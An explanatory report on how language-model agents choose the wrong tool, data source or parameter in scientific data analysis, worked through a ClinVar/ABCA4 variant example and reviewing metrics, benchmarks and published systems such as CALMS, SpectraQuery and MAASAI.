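# How language models choose the wrong tool or data source in scientific data analysis

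## How retrieval and tool calls work together in a scientific analysis

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program trained on very large collections of text to produce text. By itself, it has only what it absorbed in training and cannot look up last week's paper, open a data file or run a statistical test. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tool calls make up for this. RAG searches a collection of texts for relevant passages and gives them to the model before it answers or acts. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named program or query with specified parameter values. Scientists now combine the two in systems that read the literature, query databases and carry out whole analyses. In these systems, the model must choose, often many times in one analysis, which program to run, where to get the data and which settings to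 use.

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and using the results to decide the next step. In *Artificial Intelligence agents for biological research*, a survey of 115 studies, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) define agents to exclude systems that retrieve once, answer and stop. An agent's trace is the record of its steps, tool calls and results, and it is the first place to look when an analysis has gone wrong.

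### Searching for passages

Retrieval begins before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the program converts it the same way, multiplies its list with each passage's list entry by entry, and adds up the products. That total is the passage's score. The few best passages go into the prompt, the text from which the model works, along with the question. Minneker (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Tool Use*, a university lecture, gives the formula from the 2020 paper that introduced the method:

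P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over the top passages z. Each passage's contribution to the probability of an answer is weighted by how well the passage matches the question. Most working systems skip the sum and paste the top passages into the prompt together, so the model has to weigh them itself.

Where the program cuts a document can change what a passage means. Minneker gives the example of a contract clause that makes someone liable for damages unless they give notice within 30 days. If the program cuts the clause at "unless", one passage states the liability without the exception.

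### Calling a tool

A model learns which tools it has from their descriptions. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025), a public standard for connecting models to outside software, a tool's entry holds a unique name, an optional display title, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a formal list of the parameters and their types. An invented entry for a genetics database might look like this:

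| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `clinvar_region_search` |
| Description | Returns ClinVar records for variants in a given stretch of a human chromosome |
| Required parameters | `chromosome` (text), `start` (whole number), `stop` (whole number) |
| Optional parameter | `assembly` (GRCh37 or GRCh38) |

A wrapper is the code that turns a database or program into a tool the model can call. The model usually sees the tool's description but not the wrapper's code.

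To use the tool, the model writes the tool's name and a value for each parameter. The surrounding software checks the call against the schema, for example that `start` is a whole number and no required parameter is missing. If the check fails, the software returns an error message and the model tries again. Otherwise, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, which the model uses to choose its next step.

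In this loop, retrieval can find facts for the answer, such as a paper on the gene in question; instructions for using a tool, such as a page of database documentation; or the tool itself. An agent's tool library, the full set of tools it could use, often contains hundreds, so many systems use tool retrieval, which searches the library for a shortlist and shows the model only that. Corpas, Guio and Fatumo (2026), in *Agentic genomics*, describe packaged genomics programs that agents find this way, each with a file of plain-language instructions used both to find the program and to run it. If the search misses a fact, the answer lacks support. If it misses an instruction, the agent may run the right tool with the wrong settings. If it misses the tool, the model cannot choose it however carefully it reasons.

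A database query is both retrieval and a tool call, because the model fills in the parameters and then writes its answer from the evidence that comes back. In *CIViC MCP*, Schimmelpfennig, Cody and colleagues (2026) built a wrapper around CIViC, a public database on the clinical meaning of variants in cancer. It offers two tools, both of which require the name of a variant or combination of variants and accept a cancer type and a therapy as optional filters. They gave GPT-5 a hundred combinations of variant, cancer and therapy and asked what CIViC's evidence supported. Accuracy was 0.95 with the wrapper and 0.30 without it. However, the question already specified which database to use, and the correct answers used for scoring came from CIViC itself. The experiment therefore measures how much access to CIViC helps, not whether a model would choose to query it at the right moment.

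### One question, followed through

Suppose a biologist has sequenced the gene ABCA4 in a patient who is losing central vision. A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from the reference sequence, and inherited variants in ABCA4 cause Stargardt disease, a disorder of the retina. The biologist asks an agent which of the patient's variants are known to cause disease. The patient's file lists them by position on chromosome 1.

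**Searching the documentation.** The agent looks up how to search by position in ClinVar, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information's archive of variant classifications. A table of search fields on the help page lists `chrpos` for positions in GRCh38, the current version of the human reference genome, and `chrpos37` for positions in the older GRCh37. ClinVar searches GRCh37 if a region is typed without a version, but this rule appears much further down the page, among notes on reading the results. A retrieval program that splits the page into passages can easily return the table without the rule. The agent then has accurate but incomplete instructions, which suggest that GRCh38 is the default.

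The agent then chooses from a shortlist that includes several genetics databases with overlapping descriptions. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) describes their usual uses: ClinVar for clinical classifications, gnomAD for how common a variant is in the population, and dbSNP for standard identifiers. An agent that calls gnomAD and treats a very low frequency as a sign of disease has made a wrong-tool error, since most rare variants are harmless. A wrong-tool error means calling a tool that does not do what the task needs, or one that does not exist. A call to a nonexistent tool fails at once, but the gnomAD error is harder to notice because the call returns a valid frequency.

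The choice between ClinVar and CIViC is subtler because both cover the clinical significance of variants. ClinVar's front page listed 4,530,732 variants in July 2026. Laboratories, clinics and expert groups submit the classifications, and ClinVar's staff do not curate them. *CIViCdb 2022* (Krysiak, Danos et al., 2022) counted only 3,273 variants in CIViC, across 475 genes. Volunteers had drawn these variants from published literature, and editors had moderated them. According to its *FAQ*, CIViC excludes variants related to diseases other than cancer, so a search there for ABCA4 should find nothing. An agent that reports "no known disease-causing variants" from that search has made a wrong-source error, which means using a source that does not fit the question or leaving out one that the question needs.

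An empty result from CIViC is ambiguous even for a cancer gene, because a gene appears there only once somebody has curated evidence on it. But for a question about which drug suits a tumour with a given mutation, CIViC's evidence on drug response makes it much more relevant than ClinVar. Both databases hold relevant records on VHL, a gene behind an inherited cancer syndrome, so an agent that stops after one may miss something. A good tool description can help agents decide which databases to check. skills.sh's *clinvar database*, a description of ClinVar written for agents, includes an instruction to check a second database for variants that arise in tumours. It also lists ClinVar's size as over two million variants, less than half the current count, so descriptions need to be kept up to date.

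**Setting the genome version.** A reference genome works as a coordinate system, so a variant's position depends on the version. Switzerland Omics' *Human reference genomes quick reference* lists GRCh37, from 2009, as legacy and GRCh38, from 2013, as the current standard, but GRCh37 is still in daily use. CIViC still prefers it in its curator guide, *Coordinates*, and ClinVar publishes files in both versions. One of the patient's variants is at position 94,042,767 in GRCh38 and, as Genomenon's *How do I search for SNVs/indels by genomic positions?* shows, at 94,508,323 in GRCh37. The positions differ by 465,556 bases and the gene, ABCA4, is only about 130,000 bases long, so looking up either position in the wrong version would lead to a place outside the gene.

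The agent relies on the passage it found, so it leaves out the optional `assembly` value and requests positions 94,000,000 to 94,120,000. The wrapper passes the region on with no version, ClinVar applies GRCh37, and the returned records describe a stretch of chromosome 1 outside the patient's gene. This is a parameter error, which means calling the right tool with a missing, invented or unsuitable value.

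*Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) reports the same mismatch in tests of agents that answer genomics questions. The model Qwen consistently named the right chromosome for a DNA sequence but often gave the wrong position. The benchmark's answers used GRCh38, while the database frequently returned GRCh37 coordinates or coordinates of another kind.

One remedy is to have the model fill in less of each query. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues first let Claude Sonnet 4 write its own CIViC queries, but it frequently got types and arguments wrong, which made the queries invalid or far too broad. Error messages helped it improve, but it never performed as well as fixed queries. They therefore wrote the queries in advance and had the model supply only names. The server matches each name to the closest one in CIViC, scoring the match as twice the number of shared pairs of adjacent characters divided by the total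 number of pairs in both names. This handles spelling differences well, but it can also give different mutations a high score. EZH2 Y646F and EZH2 Y646N, for example, share eight of their nine pairs and score 0.89. Unless the server also requires a minimum score or an exact match on the mutation, a request for a variant that CIViC lacks could return evidence for a similarly named one.

**Running the query.** Suppose the agent has the right version and queries ClinVar for ABCA4, which has many records there. An ordinary wrapper, invented for this example, returns the first twenty with no sign that there are more. The agent compares the patient's variants with those twenty and reports no match. This is a silent failure, a step that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or wrong information. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) audited 15 tools from ToolUniverse, a library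 of scientific tools. For most of them, the main cause of failure was that the database's programming interface or the wrapper covered only part of the data. The paper uses the term "silent amplification" for cases where an agent then treats the partial answer as sufficient evidence. It presents its cases as illustrations and does not estimate how common such failures are.

An agent can misread the records even when it has them in full. ClinVar's classifications for inherited disease run from benign through uncertain significance to pathogenic, and when submitters disagree across those groups, the combined record reads "Conflicting classifications of pathogenicity". An agent that filters for "Pathogenic" therefore drops a variant that several laboratories call pathogenic and one calls uncertain. An agent can also mistake a "Pathogenic" label for a diagnosis. ClinVar asks submitters to mark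 a disease-causing variant for a recessive disorder as pathogenic even though a single copy causes no disease. Stargardt disease from ABCA4 is recessive, so an agent should not report one pathogenic variant in one copy of the gene as the cause of the patient's symptoms.

The order of search results can mislead a model. *Beyond GeneGPT* describes a case in which Qwen was asked for the official symbol of a gene known as TFA. TFA is one gene's official symbol and another gene's alias. Qwen sent a correct request, but the database listed the official match above the alias match, and Qwen wrongly took the official match.

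### Why the result looks right

In ordinary software, a wrong choice often makes the program crash or the file fail to open. Errors in scientific data are harder to catch because a wrong value can still pass the automatic checks. A schema can confirm that a position is a positive whole number, but position 94,042,767 passes that check in both versions of the genome, and chromosome 1 extends well past it in both. Corpas and colleagues warn that an agent that chains tools with different default versions can produce variants at incorrect positions that pass every format check but are biologically meaningless. ClinVar's answer is also correct for the region it received. Only someone who knows which region the biologist meant could spot the error, and the call does not include that information.

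Empty results also cause trouble, because "nothing found" can be a legitimate scientific finding. Without the CIViC tool, GPT-5 gave every answer in the requested format but missed 65 of the 108 cases in which CIViC held supporting evidence, usually by answering that there was none. Corpas and colleagues describe a clearer case from ClawBio, a shared collection of genomics programs for agents. One program, given an empty input file, returned "all-normal" results with recommended dosages for 51 drugs. The developers have since fixed it, and when Corpas and colleagues retested it with empty and malformed files, it stopped each time with an explicit error.

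That repair matters because an agent can act on an error message. Minneker's lecture calculates that if every step is right 90 per cent of the time, a chain of four steps is right about 66 per cent of the time, and a chain of five, the length of the ABCA4 analysis, about 59 per cent. This assumes that mistakes are independent and never repaired. The figures are too low for errors that produce a message, since the agent sees the message and tries again, but they are probably closer to the truth for silent errors.

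## How wrong choices are defined and counted

A step in an analysis can fail at four points: the shortlist, the choice of tool, the parameters and the reading of the result. The chance of a correct step is therefore a product:

P(correct step) = P(shortlist) × P(choice) × P(parameters) × P(reading)

Each probability is conditional on success at the earlier points, so the product holds even if the errors are related. P(choice), for instance, is the chance that the model picks the right tool when the shortlist contains it. If the four values are 0.80, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.95, the step succeeds 58 per cent of the time. A model that never chose wrongly would raise that to 65 per cent, and a shortlist that never missed the tool would raise it to 73 per cent. Developers who know only the overall rate cannot tell which part to work on, so they need a measure for each.

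| Part | Failure in the ABCA4 example | Measures that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlist | The list lacks the ClinVar tool | Recall at K, completeness at K |
| Choice | The agent calls gnomAD | Selection accuracy, exact set match, F1 |
| Parameters | The call omits `assembly` | Exact or graded matching of values |
| Reading | The agent takes one pathogenic copy for a diagnosis | Checks of the answer against the tool's output |

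Wrong-source errors have no separate row. If every database has its own tool, choosing the wrong database counts as an error in choosing the tool, but if one general search tool takes the database's name as a parameter, the same mistake counts as a parameter error. The product also assumes that the tool returns complete data, so a silent failure in the wrapper can make a step go wrong even when the model made no mistake.

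### Measuring the shortlist

Let R be the set of tools a request requires and L the top K tools that the retriever, the program that searches the tool library, returns. Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, uses two measures:

recall at K = |R ∩ L| / |R|, averaged over requests

completeness at K = the share of requests for which L contains all of R

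The difference matters when one tool depends on another. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026), from the tool vendor Arcade, gives the example of an agent that must find an issue in the project tracker Linear and then edit it. If the shortlist has the editing tool but not the finding tool, recall is 50 per cent and the task fails. In Arcade's own toolkits, 504 of the 1,181 tools need an identifier that only an earlier call can supply.

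Average scores hide poor results on requests that need several tools, because most test requests need only one. In ToolRet, a public benchmark of 7,961 requests, 55 per cent are single-tool requests, for which recall and completeness are equal. Zhang found that one widely used retriever had a completeness at 10 of 0.51 overall, but 0.67 on single-tool requests and 0.13 on requests that needed four or more tools.

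Zhang then checked whether completeness predicts success, using 60 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where its shortlist of 16 was complete and on 2 of the 39 where it was not. Tasks that are easy to shortlist may also be easier to carry out, so the comparison probably overstates the effect of completeness. When Zhang reran those 39 tasks and gave the agent exactly the required tools, it succeeded on 26. The other 13 failures must have come from a later part of the product.

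### Correcting for luck

A shortlist can also score well simply by being long. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, correct for this by comparing a retriever with a random draw. If a library holds N tools, of which R are relevant, and a program draws K of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one relevant tool is

P(random) = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items from n. The fraction is the chance that every tool drawn is irrelevant. For 20 tools drawn from 58, with 4 relevant, it is 0.17, so a random list contains a relevant tool 83 per cent of the time. A retriever that succeeds on 90 per cent of requests sounds good but is barely better than chance.

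The bits-over-random measure is log₂(P(observed) / P(random)), so each extra bit means doing twice as well relative to chance. In the 58-tool library, a perfect retriever scores about 1.7 bits when it returns 5 tools, 0.28 bits when it returns 20, and 0 bits when it returns the whole library.

These numbers depend on what counts as success. Repantis and colleagues count a list as successful if it contains at least one relevant tool, which suits a question that any of the four tools could answer. If the task needs all four, a random list of 20 contains the complete set only about 1.1 per cent of the time, and a retriever that always found it would score about 6.5 bits. The same list of 20 is close to useless under the one-tool rule and very good under the all-four rule. The stricter rule is usually the relevant one for scientific questions that need several databases.

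The score also measures the filter, not the model. Showing all 58 tools scores zero because nothing is filtered out, but a model may still choose well from the full list. Repantis and colleagues link low scores to agents' wrong choices, but they leave a test with tool-using agents to future work. Their only test with a language model used documents, and the model's task was to classify newsgroup posts. When it received 100 documents instead of 10, its accuracy fell from 66 to 50 per cent with one retriever and from 68 to 58 per cent with another. Each setting had 50 questions, so the drops amount to eight and five answers.

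### Scoring the choice of tools

Once the model has its shortlist, scorers can compare the tools it calls with a reference set. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, use the standard formulas:

precision = correct tools called / all tools called

recall = correct tools called / all tools required

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

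Extra tools lower precision and missing tools lower recall. Exact set match is stricter: it equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question about the gene VHL requires both ClinVar and CIViC:

| Tools called | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, CIViC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| ClinVar, CIViC, gnomAD | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 |
| ClinVar | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 |
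| ClinVar, gnomAD | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Exact match gives the same score to a needless gnomAD lookup and a skipped CIViC lookup. F1 gives them different but fairly close scores (0.80 and 0.67), although an extra lookup usually only adds time and skipping CIViC can change the conclusion. Some benchmarks therefore use recall alone. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a conversation only if the agent called every required tool with every required parameter and reproduced every expected output, and extra calls do not count against it.

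*LAMMI-Pathology* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing tissue samples, reports F1 over tool names and a second score, which gives half its weight to whether the output is valid and half to the share of calls that succeed. An agent that called gnomAD without an error would do well on the second score even if the question needed ClinVar.

### Scoring the parameters

Zhang and Zhu extend the same formulas to parameters by treating each combination of tool name, parameter name and value as one item. The ABCA4 call should have had four items: a chromosome, a start, a stop and a genome version. The agent supplied the first three correctly but left out the version. Precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86, yet the call returns records from the wrong part of the chromosome. Partial credit makes sense when parameters matter independently, but the meaning of coordinates depends on the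 genome version.

Exact matching correctly gives this call zero, but it also gives zero to a call that has "chr1" where the reference has "1", or a region a few bases wider that returns the same records. In *ToolLIFT* (2026), a program first accepts values that match exactly or numerically and rejects calls that lack a required tool, and a language model then judges most of the remaining mismatches. *Agent Seer* (2026) uses a language model to grade arguments on completeness, name, value, type, format and relevance. A missing required parameter sets the scores for value, type and format to zero, so one serious error lowers the whole average.

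That rule might still miss the ABCA4 error, because the tool's schema lists `assembly` as optional. Every matching method relies on a reference call, and a benchmark author who wrote that call from the schema's required parameters would also leave out the genome version, so the wrong call would get full marks. Scientific settings often need scoring rules written by someone who knows the program, such as the parameter score for cosmology code in the experiments on documentation.

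### Naming the errors

A score shows how often a model fails but not how. Zhang and Zhu sort failures into six types:

| Stage | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Invented tool | Calling `clinvar_gene_lookup` when no such tool exists |
| Selection | Missing tool | Never querying CIViC for VHL |
| Selection | Extra tool | Querying gnomAD when nothing depends on frequency |
| Invocation | Incorrect parameter | GRCh37 instead of GRCh38 |
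| Invocation | Missing parameter | No genome version |
| Invocation | Extra parameter | A therapy filter that nobody asked for |

One study tested 24 models on 1,750 tasks built from public web services in areas such as finance and communication. For nearly every model, the most common selection error was leaving out a required tool. GPT-4o had the highest F1 for tool selection, 89 per cent, which fell to 82 per cent when parameters also had to match. Human experts chose the reference answers from candidates written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an earlier Gemini model, so the first two may have had an advantage in the test.

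The error figures are shares of each model's own errors, so a higher share does not mean that a model made that error more often. Invented tools made up 47 per cent of GPT-4o's selection errors and 38 per cent of those of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model whose F1 was only 49 per cent. For example, a model that made 10 errors, 5 of them inventions, invented far fewer tools than a model that made 100 errors, 38 of them inventions.

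The six types don't cover an agent that makes a correct call and then misunderstands the result. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a synthesis of 27 papers on agents' failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) describe a scheme that does, with separate types for errors in invoking the tool, specifying the input, execution and interpreting the output. Another scheme they cover, ToolScan, has seven types, including repeated calls and badly formatted output. They conclude that models have become fairly good at choosing a function for a single request but do much worse when they must keep track of earlier results or decide whether to call a tool.

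### What one accuracy figure hides

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, present WildToolBench, a set of 1,024 tasks in 256 conversations modelled on real users' behaviour. They describe two kinds of model: "cautious" ones that tend to decline a task and "eager" ones that tend to act and pick the wrong tool. Their examples are Gemini 2.0 Thinking and Grok 4. Those two also differ in accuracy (61 and 50 per cent), so a clearer comparison is between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which completed 56.3 and 56.5 per cent of tasks. The paper gives shares of errors, which the number of failed tasks turns back into counts:

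| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 448 | 445 |
| "Refusal" | 152 | 42 |
| "Wrong Refusal" | 17 | 50 |
| "Wrong Name / Missing Info" | 35 | 87 |

A model that declines to answer and one that takes data from the wrong database can have the same accuracy, but these failures have very different consequences in a scientific analysis. A biologist notices when an agent declines to answer, but may not notice that it used the wrong database.

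The labels are less reliable for the paper's own examples. Gemini 2.0 Thinking has 98 errors under "Refusal" and 13 under "Wrong Refusal", while Grok 4 has 19 and 87, so their combined totals are almost equal. Combining the two labels doesn't affect the large difference in wrong-tool errors, which is 32 for Gemini and 123 for Grok. All these models date from 2025 and newer ones have replaced them, so the counts illustrate how to read a benchmark rather than how current models behave.

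### When several routes are right

The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines tool selection accuracy as the share of steps at which the agent picked the labelled tool. This measure works only if each step has one right answer, and often there are several. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) instead scores the effects that an agent achieves, and 15.5 per cent of its 4,651 checkpoints accept two or more interchangeable tools, in one case twelve. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) compares each shortlist of tools with several valid combinations and keeps the best score, because scoring against a single labelled combination counts good alternatives as failures.

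A mistake early in a chain of tool calls can also make later calls wrong. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to eight calls in which each tool turned one number into another using a formula hidden from the model. They tested each model both with a correct history of earlier calls and with its own earlier results. On chains of six calls, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got 57 per cent of calls right with the correct history and 18 per cent with its own results.

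Part of that collapse came from the scoring. After one wrong call, the model holds a number that is not in the reference solution and cannot work out the one the reference expects. Exact matching therefore marked all 869 calls that followed a mistake as wrong, however sensible they were. Noorain and colleagues rescored each call by whether it was correct given the number the model held. With this scoring, an earlier mistake lowered accuracy by about 15 per cent for Llama and 32 per cent for another small model, compared with a history without mistakes. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and the task was artificial.

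If an agent picks the wrong variant and then looks up that variant's frequency correctly, exact matching counts two errors, while the alternative counts only the wrong variant. The alternative locates the mistake better, but an agent can score high under it and still reach the wrong result.

### Scoring the answer or the steps

Scoring only the final answer avoids the need for a reference route. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach for chemistry agents. A language model judges the answer, and a correct one counts even if the agent used fewer tools than the reference. Tool selection is a secondary score that helps explain failures.

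Scoring only the final answer can credit an agent that was right by luck. For example, an agent that searches ClinVar in the wrong genome version and reports no known disease-causing variants will be right about every patient who has none. An agent can also answer from what the model learned in training without consulting any source. Scoring the steps exposes both cases but misses an agent that makes every call correctly and then misreads the result. DynamicMCPBench, for example, does not check the final answer in its standard scoring. It also gives the agent the tools it needs from the start, so its scores don't measure how well tools are shortlisted.

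*ParaAgent* (2026) combines the two approaches in training agents. A language model checks whether the answer is complete and correct, whether the tool results support its claims, and whether those results contain enough evidence for the task. An honest report that the tools failed passes the check on support and fails the other two. The check on support comes closest to measuring P(reading) because it compares the answer with what the tool returned. Its accuracy depends on the judge, and this report covers how well automatic judges agree alongside the reviews of complete analyses and the audits of tools. Questions that span several databases also need a score for the route between them, which the report covers with the tests of finding data sources.

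Step scores can also miss errors that produce no error message. *AI Agent Systems* recommends reporting a recovery rate, the share of tasks that an agent still completes after a tool fails. If a wrapper returns the first twenty ClinVar records as if they were the full set, no failure is recorded, so the recovery rate doesn't count the error.

### What removing a tool measures

Researchers also study tools by ablation, in which they remove a tool and measure how much worse the agent does. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did this when they compared GPT-5 with and without the CIViC wrapper. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a test removes both the tool's operation and the information that its output shows the model.

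They studied an agent that answers questions by writing SQL, the standard language for database queries. The agent knew the concepts in each database but not the names of the tables and columns that held them. One of its tools, a translator, turned structured requests into SQL, and its output was the only place where the agent could see those names. Khoeurn and colleagues compared the full agent, the agent without the translator, and an agent with a read-only lookup that returned the same names but wrote no SQL. The effect of removing the translator then splits into two parts:

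(full − removed) = (full − lookup) + (lookup − removed)

On 197 tasks in Google's BigQuery database service, with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full agent succeeded 64.8 per cent of the time, the agent without the translator 58.2 per cent and the agent with the lookup 83.1 per cent. In percentage points, that gives

+6.6 = −18.3 + 24.9

The agent benefited greatly from seeing the names but did worse when it had to get them through the translator. An ordinary ablation would have shown only the 6.6 difference, which was not statistically significant, and suggested that the translator hardly mattered.

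The size of an ablation effect also depends on what the model can guess. On another 135 tasks, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code. Without the translator, this reduced success from 76.8 to 22.2 per cent, because the agent could no longer infer the names. With the translator, success barely changed, from 80.0 to 79.0 per cent. Ablation would now make the translator seem indispensable, but the lookup still did better, at 87.4 per cent.

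On BigQuery, the agent saw about as many relevant columns with the translator (13.6 on average) as with the lookup (13.7), so the comparison is fair in that important respect. But the translator could not process 67 of the 436 predefined calculations on BigQuery, and requests for these made up about a quarter of the tasks on which it did worse than the lookup. The −18.3-point result therefore applies to this translator, not to translators in general.

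The same split applies to scientific databases. A ClinVar tool runs searches, but its results also show the agent which classifications exist and what the records look like. An agent without the tool loses both, so a drop in its score does not show whether it needed the search or only a good description of the data. Small drops may just be variation between runs. When Khoeurn and colleagues ran the full agent three times on the same BigQuery tasks, 18 to 22 per cent of tasks switched between success and failure between any two runs, and the overall success rate moved by up to 6.1 points.

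## What reports on working systems show

Research groups that build a system for scientific analysis usually describe its design, demonstrate it on a few tasks and publish scores from a small test. Their reports are a good guide to the choices a model faces in real work, but they seldom include how often it chooses wrongly. The examples here are four systems built for X-ray facilities, battery research, astronomy and particle physics.

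### Where a wrong choice can enter

*Opportunities for Retrieval and Tool Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Facilities* (Prince, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes CALMS, the Context-Aware Language Model for Science, a system built at Argonne National Laboratory in the US to help visiting scientists plan experiments and run instruments. For each question, CALMS retrieves the four closest passages from the facilities' documentation, and it can also call tools. In the one demonstration on a real instrument, a user asked for a diffractometer, which measures how a crystal scatters X-rays, to move to a particular peak of tungsten diselenide. The model called a tool that looked up the crystal's lattice constants, the dimensions of its repeating unit, in a public database called the Materials Project. It then passed them to a second tool, which calculated the motor positions and moved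 the instrument.

If the database holds several crystal structures for one formula, the wrong one could be chosen at the lookup, and its lattice constants would send the instrument to the wrong place without an error message. The model had little chance to choose the wrong tool, though, because it had only two and the user's message named both steps in order. A co-author's web page reproduces the message (danielzt12, 2023, *operating scientific instruments with LLMs*).

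SpectraQuery (Vangara, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) has to choose between parts of a database. It is designed for questions that need both measurements and literature. The measurements are Raman spectra, which show how a material's vibrating atoms change the colour of scattered laser light, taken from a battery cathode at 114 points in time as the battery charged and discharged. A program fitted the peaks in each spectrum and stored their heights, positions and widths in two tables. Given a question, GPT-4 writes an SQL query for the tables and a keyword query for a collection of 50 documents. The system runs both queries at once, and the model writes its answer from the combined results.

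A safety check rejects any SQL that tries to change the data or names a third table, but it doesn't test whether a permitted query matches the question. The program also discards every peak that it fitted with a confidence below 0.98, so a missing row could mean either that the peak vanished or that the fit was poor. This ambiguity affects one of the test questions, which asks where certain peaks disappear entirely. The literature query goes out before anyone has seen the data, so it can't follow up an unexpected result. Vangara and colleagues therefore suggest a second round of searching.

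*MAASAI* (Riggi, Ingallinera and colleagues, 2026) describes an astronomy assistant that chooses tools in stages. One model assesses the request and suggests which of seven kinds of worker it needs, such as image, catalogue or literature workers. A planner then breaks complex requests into steps and assigns a worker to each. Every worker has its own set of tools, so each chooses from a short list, but if a step goes to the wrong worker, the right tool may not be available.

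MAASAI also keeps separate document collections for radio astronomy, solar physics and exoplanets, and it chooses between them using hints about the request's domain or the worker in charge. A wrong hint would cause a wrong-source error, but the answer would still cite real documents. The planner can search the collections too, but it uses the passages it finds only for planning. The literature worker searches again to find the evidence for the answer. This separation is sensible because a passage that helps to choose a method may not support any claim about the result. However, if a plan has no literature step, MAASAI can pass the planner's passages to later workers as background, which weakens the separation.

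Hammad and Nojiri (2026), in *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition*, address a different problem, which is that a program can run without errors and still compute something other than what the scientist meant. Their workflow writes analysis code for particle collisions. The user supplies a task card, which lists the required event selections and plots. A model compares the card with a register of ready-made functions and recommends the relevant ones to the model that writes the code. This step resembles tool retrieval, except that a language model selects the functions. The register and other specialist instructions are stored in a domain package, which users can replace to adapt the workflow to another science.

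After the program is written, a "tracer" model describes how it computes each item on the card, and a "critique" model compares that description with the card. Another model, the "oracle", looks for ambiguities in the card and proposes two readings of each. Wrong choices can therefore enter through the helpers, the objects the code passes to them, or an unrequested assumption.

### What the tests measured

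| System | What the developers tested | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALMS | Answers about four research facilities | 8 questions | GPT-3.5 averaged 4.6 out of 5 with documents, 0.5 without |
| SpectraQuery | SQL queries | 30 questions | GPT-5 judged about 80% correct |
| MAASAI | Labels for radio images | 5,718 and 3,835 images | F1 of 0.72 and 0.88, against 0.53 and 0.37 for GPT-5.5 |
| MAASAI | Answers from the literature | 94 questions | GPT-5.5 gave an average of 3.56 out of 5 |
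| Particle physics workflow | Generated programs | 5 tasks, 10 runs each | All 50 ran, but every program for two of the tasks had errors |

Prince and colleagues asked one question about planning an experiment and one about running equipment at each of four facilities. They graded the answers for relevance, invented content and completeness. When asked about a program for simulating images, both GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open model, invented one called ImageSim without documents but found the real one, Ingrained, with them. Without documents, Vicuna also described a hospital scan when asked how to start a tomography scan. Documents clearly helped, but Vicuna still invented content in two of the eight answers it gave with them.

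None of this tests whether the model chooses the right tool. The evidence on that comes from the diffractometer demonstration, which worked with GPT-3.5. The developers could not run it with Vicuna because open models did not follow the required call format. Both models are now long out of date.

GPT-5 scored SpectraQuery on 30 queries in three rounds, giving each query 1, 0.5 or 0. Vangara and colleagues report that 80.0, 78.3 and 78.3 per cent of queries were fully correct. But 78.3 per cent of 30 is 23.5, so these figures are probably average scores that include half marks. If so, at most 23 queries were fully correct in the second and third rounds. One retrieval score has a similar problem. Each question had five relevant papers, so a single search result could recover at most a fifth of them, yet the paper reports a recall of 0.433 for one result.

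The paper describes three types of mistake in the SQL but doesn't count them by type: leaving out one of several conditions, reversing a "greater than" sign, and joining the tables wrongly when comparing points in time. All three would normally return a plausible table of numbers, and the next step can't catch them. When the model had 15 passages, GPT-5 judged 29 of the 30 answers fully supported by the evidence, but that evidence included whatever the SQL had returned, so an accurate summary of the wrong data counts as fully supported.

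Three battery scientists, all professional colleagues of the developers, rated ten answers. They gave an average of 4.17 out of 5 for scientific accuracy but only 3.27 for how easily they could trace the citations. One of the answers they saw gives an average peak height, 707.69, as a y coordinate on a grid with 30 positions per side. Another reports a ratio of 29 between two carbon peaks, where a value above 1 already indicates significant disorder. It concludes that the carbon is disordered and does not mention that a very small or badly fitted second peak could also produce such a number.

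MAASAI's image tests contain thousands of images, but each test used the same written request for every image, so they include only one or two requests that require a choice of tool. The gains over GPT-5.5 mostly show that software built for radio images labels them better than a general model, though GPT-5.5 did better on extended sources, with an F1 of 0.74 to MAASAI's 0.56. Riggi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't separate the contributions of the system's parts.

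In one demonstration, MAASAI and GPT-5.5 each had to find the radio sources in an image with a conventional source-finding program and then look for matches in SIMBAD, an astronomical database. MAASAI used caesar and found 201 sources, while GPT-5.5 used Aegean and found 138. Both programs fit the request, and the demonstration had no reference list of true sources, so neither count can be marked right or wrong. An astronomer could get a very different source count depending on which program the system chose, and the request left that choice open.

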